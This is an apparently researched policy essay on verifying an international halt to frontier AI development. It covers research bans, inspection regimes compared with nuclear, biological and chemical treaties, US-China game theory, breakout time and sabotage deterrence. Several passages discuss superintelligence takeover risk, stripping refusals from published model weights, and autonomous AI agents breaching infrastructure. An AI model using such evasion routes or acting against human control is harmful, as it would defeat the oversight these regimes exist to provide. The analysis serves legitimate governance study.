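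A ban could slow the discovery and spread of new methods, but it could not make people forget what they already know. Scher and colleagues expect this slowing to achieve a lot, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A large secret programme would probably attract notice, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might not.

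Watching researchers also becomes less useful as AI takes over their work, because fewer people are left who might seek asylum or reveal something in an interview. Under the draft, anyone could run a published model on 16 unmonitored chips and use it to look for better training methods. To prevent that, the regime would have to inspect what people did with even small numbers of chips, which comes close to monitoring the whole population.

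Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, given a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Anyone with a copy of a model's published weights might also be able to train it not to refuse. Scher and colleagues would prefer to stop before anyone has trained a model that can do much of the research. If most of the acceleration in that research already comes from Anthropic's models, it may be too late for that, although the company has not published their weights.

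### How to use the time

Even an imperfect research ban could make a compute limit last considerably longer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If a ban slowed the decline to 1.5-fold a year, the same fall would take 11 years, and at 1.2-fold it would take 25. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. To stretch a hundredfold fall over 25 years, the ban would have to prevent about five-sixths of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, if the true rate without a ban is threefold a year, and more than nine-tenths if it is tenfold.

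Others see compute controls as a way to gain time for other measures. In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Wiblin and Heim discussed what would happen once a home computer could train a dangerous model, which they thought might be only a decade or two away. They saw no lasting solution except defence, with governments and large companies using more capable AI to detect and stop attacks by weaker systems. Neither found this comforting, because the systems would fight too quickly for people to take part in the decisions.

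Scher and colleagues support better defences but don't think they would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, securing every important computer system might take years, and attackers could strike in the meantime. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

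IFP suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, but does not call for a halt now. Companies that reached that point would move chips and staff to safety research, stronger defences or wider use of existing AI. In the meantime, IFP wants the American government to spend more on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics and on the technology for verifying an agreement. These measures would be worth having even if AI research never accelerated dramatically, so they are easier to justify than a research ban. They would do more against criminals, hostile states and limited accidents than against a superintelligence.

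A long halt would also make it harder for governments to have more capable AI than anyone who threatens them, which is the defence Heim hopes for. A government that obeyed the draft could not train a more capable general-purpose model, so if a hidden project succeeded after ten years, the defenders would be relying largely on models from before the halt. They could still develop specialised systems, for vaccine design for example, and would have had ten years to prepare in other ways.

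## What earlier arms-inspection regimes achieved

A halt lasting decades would require rival governments to keep admitting inspectors. Governments have tried inspections for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors have generally been good at monitoring what a state declared, but they have often discovered what it hid only because of a war, a defector or an accident.

### The nuclear test ban

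In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no agreed way to check on each other, and some American officials came to suspect secret Soviet tests. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the moratorium held for nearly three years. Moscow ended it with a radio announcement on 30 August 1961, and two months later set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests in September but waited until the following April to resume atmospheric tests, partly because Kennedy worried about world opinion.

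The talks on a permanent ban got stuck on underground tests. Seismographs could detect them but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. Moscow said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying. A chronology in TIME and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) give the two sides' positions:

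| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

In December 1962 Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer on the number of inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side understood Dean to have offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

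In a *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the deadlock. About 73% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that the Americans could use only in the Kuriles. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country.

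An article in War on the Rocks points out that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not scientific findings. The failure may not have been the near miss this suggests. Wiesner was not sure that Moscow wanted a ban at all, and when the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections.

The three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout. But the State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons. The two superpowers went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests. Some of these released radioactive debris that crossed borders, which the treaty forbade. Documents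 published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments mostly avoided criticizing each other in public over these possible breaches.

Moscow eventually accepted inspectors under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Americans kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Detection of underground nuclear tests also improved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty has not come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

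### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them. Each must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. For the treaty's first two decades, they mostly visited only sites where a state had declared material.

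Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha without finding anything wrong. After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. They uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never entered. A defector told them what to look for. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks taking enrichment equipment away, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

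The inspectors were right about Iraq again in 2003. That March, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway and found no such programme.

In 1997 the IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers. A state that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take swabs that reveal microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. But the protocol is voluntary. According to Energy Jobline (2025), 31 states had full safeguards agreements but no protocol in force in 2024, and the IAEA could say only that the material they had declared was still in peaceful use. It was still assessing whether another 61 states had anything undeclared.

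In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating. The country declared a small amount of plutonium in 1992, but the IAEA's chemical analysis showed it had probably separated more than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the NPT. From 1994, a deal with the United States kept its reactor frozen under the watch of inspectors, but the deal later broke down. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. An IAEA leaflet, *Safeguards in 2025*, still lists being ready to return to the country among the agency's goals.

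Military attacks can also interrupt inspectors' access. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the agency's director general said that full inspections had not resumed. Airstrikes to enforce an AI agreement could likewise destroy equipment but leave inspectors knowing less about what remains.

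The IAEA is small for the work it does. It has about 2,500 staff. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, roughly the price of 15,000 H100s, and only part of the budget goes to inspection. In June 2026 the EU told the agency's board that more than half the member states had not paid their contributions. The agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

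Nuclear Engineering International reports that nuclear inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, at more than 1,300 sites, or about 11 days per site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That is no larger than the number of nuclear sites, so a regime that visited only those data centres might need an inspectorate of about the same size. Spending 11 days at each of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW would take 8 to 23 times as many inspection days as in 2023. Stationing one inspector permanently at each of 1,000 large sites would take 26 times as many.

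The IAEA's record also offers little evidence of how great powers would treat inspectors at home. The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept inspection, though they let inspectors into civilian sites they have chosen themselves. An AI agreement, by contrast, would have to start with the most important data centres in the United States and China.

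### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, mostly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

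Biopreparat weakens the case for relying on informants to expose large secret projects. It employed tens of thousands of people, several times the number thought to do frontier AI research, yet it stayed secret for about fifteen years. However, the Soviet Union was an unusually closed society, and many of its scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors in the United States might have corrected that belief.

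States negotiated for six years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. War on the Rocks attributes the failure to ordinary politics, including disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls, but adds that the technology made agreement harder. Equipment for making a biological weapon looks much like equipment for making a vaccine, and companies everywhere use it.

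*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that bans on biological and chemical weapons matter even when states break them. Hardly any government now admits to having biological weapons, and scientists cannot openly say they work on them, which probably limits how much the weapons affect world affairs. A similar stigma could slow AI research by keeping it out of journals and universities. It would do less to slow a government willing to run a large secret program, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, its biological weapons organization.

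### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to what an AI regime would need. It binds the United States, Russia and China as well as smaller states, and it has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with roughly 500 staff. Inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. They also visit private chemical plants that make ordinary products such as pesticides and plastics.

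Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member country. That country has to admit the inspectors but can cover equipment and log off its computers to protect its secrets. No member has ever used this right. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused country would retaliate. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues also relies on challenge inspections.

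Declared stocks were again easier to deal with than hidden ones. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent, Novichok, to try to kill a former Russian spy in England, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships carried them all away within a year, during a civil war. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and in 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that blamed Syria. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites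 that Syria had never declared.

Inspectors had therefore removed most, but not all, of Syria's chemical weapons. For ordinary arms control this is a good result, because the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals removed could kill far more people than whatever Syria kept. But a state that hid even a small part of its AI computing might still have enough to build superintelligence.

### Where AI chips fit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work is applied to AI in War on the Rocks, compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large data centre is as easy to see as a silo but, like a fermenter, has both civilian and military uses. The same chips may serve customers, medical researchers and an intelligence agency in a single day, so an inspector looking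 for forbidden AI training may also learn how a rival prepares for war.

The better comparison depends on how large a chip cluster must be before the rules cover it. If the limit is high, inspectors mainly have to watch sites as conspicuous as missile silos. Lowering it brings in smaller sites that are harder to spot, which makes the task more like verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

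If governments cannot agree on inspections, they might repeat the compromise of 1963 and restrict only the largest data centres, which they can see from outside. Developers would then have a reason to use smaller ones. This would set them back more than testing underground set back weapons designers, because splitting a training run across many sites makes it much less efficient, at least for now.

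Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, some of which flows through pipes as a liquid or gas, because each chip can carry a serial number. But a count that would show plutonium missing after a state diverted it to a bomb would not show that chips had trained a forbidden model, because the chips would still be in their racks. Nor would it reveal the theft of a model's weights, since the thief takes only a copy. Chemical plants can protect their data by keeping computers logged off while inspectors look for nerve agents, but this would not work well in a data centre, where inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

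A state that expelled AI inspectors might also move faster than North Korea, which took almost four years between leaving the NPT and its first nuclear test. A data centre like Huawei's at Horinger could exceed the lowest proposed compute limit within hours. Other governments might have longer than that to respond, since exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much longer.

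### How much the nuclear analogy is worth

AI executives often cite the IAEA as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval published in Russian, argued that the comparison gives nuclear governance too much credit and hides important differences.

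The article attributes much of the restraint to superpower pressure and cost. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have nuclear weapons and got them. The article also credits luck for the absence of nuclear war, citing mainly the Cuban missile crisis.

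Inspectors were not alone in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But pressure works only on programmes that somebody has found, and inspectors are one way of finding them. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, whereas nine have them now. The treaty, American pressure and high costs all probably contributed to this slower spread, but it is hard to say how much each did.

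The article's case about AI itself is more mixed. It says that nuclear materials are easier to track than the components of AI. That is clearly true of software, since a model can be copied and adapted, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* notes in its account of the article, but it is less true of chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, defend the analogy because both technologies need physical inputs in limited supply. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reply in effect that AI is too general for this to help much. They think the nuclear model encourages people to expect too much control and distracts them from rules for particular sectors.

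Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that arms control has depended on tests, quantities or uses that others could see, and doubts that artificial general intelligence would offer any of these. Unlike a nuclear test, a secret training run produces no seismic signal, but chips are a quantity that a regime could count.

The *Foreign Affairs* article also stresses that private companies are building AI faster than governments can regulate them. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that private ownership need not prevent inspection, though chemical companies were not competing to make nerve gas. The article's other worry, that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, is harder to answer, but even Hiroshima did not lead to quick agreement. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*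 recalls that in 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology through the Baruch plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The IAEA did not exist until 1957. A similar delay would do far more harm to an AI regime, because AI training is improving much faster than the process of turning uranium into a bomb did.

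## Whether the United States and China would agree, comply and enforce

The United States and China lead the world in AI, so a global monitoring regime would need both to join and comply. Rivals have sometimes made and kept such agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. It is less clear whether these two would give up a technology that each expects to make it stronger. That depends largely on what their leaders think superintelligence would do to whoever built it.

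### The bargain as a game

Suppose each government must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back its AI developers or race to build superintelligence. Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff, that represents how good it is for a player. In this illustration, the status quo has a payoff of 0, lasting dominance over the other country 10, living under the other's dominance −10, and human extinction −100.

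Let p be the probability that a superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it. A government that races alone gets 10(1 − p) − 100p, and its rival gets −10(1 − p) − 100p. If both race with equal chances of winning, the possible victory and the possible defeat cancel out, and each gets −100p.

| Outcome for one government | Payoff if p is 5% | Payoff if p is 20% | Payoff if p is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
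| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −12 | −100 |
| Its rival races alone | −14.5 | −28 | −100 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 | −100 |

If p is 5%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 4.5 instead of 0 against a rival that holds back, and −5 instead of −14.5 against one that races. Both governments therefore race and get −5 each, although each would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

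If p is 100%, a government that races against a restrained rival lowers its payoff from 0 to −100. If the rival is already racing, everyone dies whatever the government does. Holding back can never make things worse, so two governments that were certain that racing would cause extinction would have no reason to race.

MIRI's optimism about a treaty rests on payoffs like those in the last column. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls AI development "a race to suicide" that no informed leader would want to win. It points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die. It concedes that a reckless state might defect if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but MIRI thinks those odds are badly wrong.

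Pessimists about a treaty usually assume that governments see their situation as something like the 5% column. An essay in Lawfare, which argues against racing, attributes the race to the belief that the winner will rule the world and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. MIRI and its critics could therefore agree about how governments respond to incentives but disagree about a treaty, because they disagree about what leaders believe or can be persuaded to believe.

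The 20% column has a different logic. A government does best by doing whatever its rival does, so it should hold back only if it is confident enough that the rival will too. With these payoffs, the confidence it needs is

(1 − p) / 10p

or 40% when p is 20%, and 10% when p is 50%. Inspectors can supply that confidence. When p is below about 9%, no amount of confidence is enough, and inspections help only if a penalty follows a violation.

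A government that regards defeat as almost as bad as extinction needs more reassurance that its rival is not cheating. If living under the rival's dominance counts as −90 instead of −10, the confidence it needs at a p of 20% rises from 40% to 77%. A leader could therefore take the danger of superintelligence seriously and still race out of fear that the other side was cheating.

President Trump's public statements suggest a very low p. In September 2026 he called the idea that AI would take over "a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI.)

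The two countries are also less evenly matched than the players in the table. A government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, while the one behind might welcome it. But a leader far enough ahead could slow down alone and still stay ahead. mtslive raises this possibility in *America First*, arguing that only the United States can produce a frontier model and questioning whether China would overtake it. The argument is worth taking seriously, but it can justify a pause no longer than the lead, which Scher and colleagues put at around six months.

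### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

Even two governments that wanted to limit their AI development might not agree on inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have proposed a general explanation of why arms control is so rare, and Mark Daley applied it to AI in War on the Rocks in August 2026. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if each side can tolerate the least access that would satisfy the other. In 1963 the two superpowers could not compromise between seven inspections a year and three.

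This transparency-security trade-off is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside and must inspect sites where permitted and forbidden work happen together. A monitor in a data centre might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could redirect its computing in an emergency, where the bottlenecks are, which sites serve its security agencies and how its best laboratory organises training.

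AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could start with simple methods, such as questioning staff and examining hardware by hand. These methods would probably make a large secret training run very difficult at any site inspectors could enter. But this is the access a rival would be most reluctant to give, so the need for it is part of the reason political will is lacking.

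*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says that former American officials recommend discussing AI safety with China because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may be wary of inspections for the same reason, since inspectors would learn far more than diplomats.

IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign AI computing without the other country's help. This would reduce the problem, because inspectors would need less access if the agencies could establish some facts from outside.

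### Daley's objection to better sensors

Daley argues that technology can both ease and worsen the trade-off. Satellites and remote sensors can reveal activity without a foreign inspector entering the building, but the AI systems that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the owner handed it over.

Routine compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of when chips were out of service might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine either with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and shipping records to work out when the next model was due. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in data the rival stores today. Every improvement in detection therefore makes inspection riskier for the inspected country.

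Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. If a state withholds data to protect itself, some doubt about its compliance remains. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite that doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability. The regime must be able to separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected country must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore whatever else they see is not enough. He says it remains conjecture whether anyone could achieve filterability against a determined state.

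Power metering is an example of how filterability would work. Kimpson and colleagues' method for recognising training needs at least two power readings a second, or 172,800 a day. A rival with all those readings could study the site's routine in detail. A sealed device could analyse them on site and release only a yes or no each day, the smallest amount of information that would still be useful. Several groups have proposed neutral data centres that would use the same principle.

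Even with a sealed device, the owner would have to be sure that it contained no hidden transmitter. Each alarm, false or not, would lead to questions whose answers revealed more information. Deleting the readings every night would protect the owner from better analysis in future, but it would also prevent inspectors from checking past readings for ways of cheating discovered later.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) suggests giving some of the work to countries without frontier laboratories, such as Australia, because they would have no companies to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's methods. The article concedes that Beijing would probably not see an American ally as neutral, and proposes Australia as one contributor to a multilateral body. Such a body might reassure a company worried about trade secrets, but would do less for the Chinese army, since Australia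 shares intelligence with the United States.

The two governments could also settle for declaring large training runs without limiting them. Daley thinks this would make sense for two countries that both expected to keep building, thought a small lead would not last, and feared surprise more than they valued secrecy. Such an agreement would need some of the same monitoring as a ban, so it could give both sides practice at it.

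### Breakout time

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. In the 5% column, a government gains 4.5 by racing while its rival holds back, so a guaranteed penalty worth more than 4.5 would remove the temptation. If inspectors detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 9, almost the whole value of dominance. It would also have to take effect before the cheating country won lasting dominance, because after that the country could ignore it.

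The time available to respond is the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. For AI, the breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a country already has in place.

Huawei's site at Horinger would take about a year to reach the highest proposed limit, 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the capacity, could reach it in about 25 days. China would therefore have much less warning of an American breach than the United States would have of a Chinese one, at least if each country used only its best-known site. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for changes to American data centres before signing.

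Building superintelligence might take longer than passing the limit, but nobody knows how much longer. The breakout time would also shrink as training methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold in a year, Colossus 2 could then train in 2.5 days a model that now takes it 25 days. Governments could gain some time by removing the fast connections between groups of chips, since anyone breaking the agreement would have to rebuild the network before starting a large run.

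### Export controls and sanctions

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries that stayed outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips. This is a strong threat against a country with no chip industry, but a government that loses access to new chips can still use its old ones. Export controls would limit how far a violator could expand over several years but would have almost no effect over the next 25 days.

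They also invite retaliation. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

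China has strong sanctions available. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It could also bring back its controls on rare earths, though that would wreck the two countries' trade truce. Each country's ability to hurt the other might help to sustain an agreement, because either could respond to a breach without using military force. But a government that expects its own sanctions to hurt it will want very good evidence of a breach before it imposes them.

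A government may also delay enforcement because it has other priorities. Head Topics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips. When reporters asked about divisions over China within his administration, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He has also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. If an agreement left penalties to the president's discretion, the president would be similarly tempted to wait until after the next summit.

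Another weakness of export controls as a penalty is that the United States already uses them to stay ahead. A threat deters only if the other side believes that compliance will be rewarded, so American officials would have to persuade China that they would relax the controls in return. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, instead proposes tightening them now to extend the American lead and gain leverage in later negotiations. A country that is far behind has more reason to sign an agreement, but also more reason to suspect a trick. Mint reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September, the state-backed *Global Times* said his real aim was to curb China's AI through technological barriers.

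### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of enforcement that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's work on AI. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival nearing decisive superiority in AI. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move on to physical attacks on power plants or data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes the situation between the great powers.

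A government that races alone cannot expect the table's payoff of 10 if its rival will sabotage the project before it is finished. Neither side has to trust the other or admit its inspectors, so deterrence avoids much of the transparency-security trade-off. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities.

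Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, were among those who questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas this proposal would require a state to act first, against a project still under way, relying on spies to judge how far along it was. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that rivals need a clear line well before AI takes over AI research, because after that they might have too little time to react.

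Sabotage may also only delay a project, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and move the work to other chips. Fear of attack would give governments a reason to bury their data centres and spread training across many sites, which would make every kind of monitoring harder. Supporters can answer that delay is enough if the attacker is willing to repeat the attack, and that nobody can easily hide a site the size of Colossus 2. That answer is convincing for today's largest projects, but it would fail for a small hidden cluster, which neither saboteurs nor inspectors could find.

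Wang has become less reassuring about what happens if deterrence fails. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Military force

MIRI's supplement says, as Yudkowsky does, that states might have to use force as a last resort, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

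The precedent fits most countries much better than it fits the United States or China. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A coalition of the United States, China, Russia and the main European powers could probably deter most other countries from defying it, and might never have to fight. But if the United States or China were building superintelligence, the other would have to consider attacking a nuclear power, and most of the coalition's strength would be divided between the two sides.

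Whether such a threat is believable also depends on how strongly the government making it believes in the danger. A government might risk nuclear war to stop a training run if it were sure its own people would otherwise die, but it probably would not if it put the danger at 5%, and its rival would know that. The threat of force therefore cannot make up for a lack of conviction about the danger.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

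Governments would rarely be certain that a violation had occurred. Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden project. It then receives a report of a kind that turns up in 80% of cases when such a project exists and in 10% of cases when it does not. The chance that the project exists rises to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

so the rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the figure to 77%. But the agency might have to wait weeks for it, and a large site could break any of the proposed limits in that time.

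Two members might also look at the same evidence and want to respond differently. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that a suspected project exists, and that it would succeed if it did. Ignoring it would mean accepting a 28% risk of extinction for a government that put p, the chance that a successful project causes extinction, at 95%, but only a 1.5% risk for one that put p at 5%. The first government might want to attack at once, while the second would think an attack far more dangerous than the project.

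Daley proposes that the parties decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. If records looked suspicious, a joint technical body would ask for managed access, in which the owner shows inspectors what they need to see and covers the rest. This would leave less to improvise in a crisis. But the plan depends on the accused country's cooperation, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could refuse a challenge inspection, leaving the suspicion unresolved.

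AI agents acting on their own would make things worse. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November 2026 that if agents like those that breached Australia's Medicare portal broke into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that the United States was not attacking. This would be especially dangerous under the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because China would have been told to expect deliberate sabotage.

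Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help in such a case. But it is unclear what would count as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the channel.

### Employees and voters

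In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt, but it is notable that so many of the people who would have to slow down want their government to be able to require it.

IFP found some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP could not rule out. It also found "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. It favours preparing now, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce badly designed rules, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

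The American public seems more worried about AI than its government is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and only 8% thought too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too quick. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a politician who promised to slow it down might not get much credit.

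Concern was even greater in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. According to El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report on the same poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, and another 30% wanted to pause it. El Balad also reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

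Those last two answers are compatible, but harder to reconcile when a question sets one against the other. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. An agreement that reliably bound China as well would spare voters that choice, which is a political argument for verification. The polls are weaker evidence that Americans would accept what a strict agreement involves, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

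### The positions of the two governments

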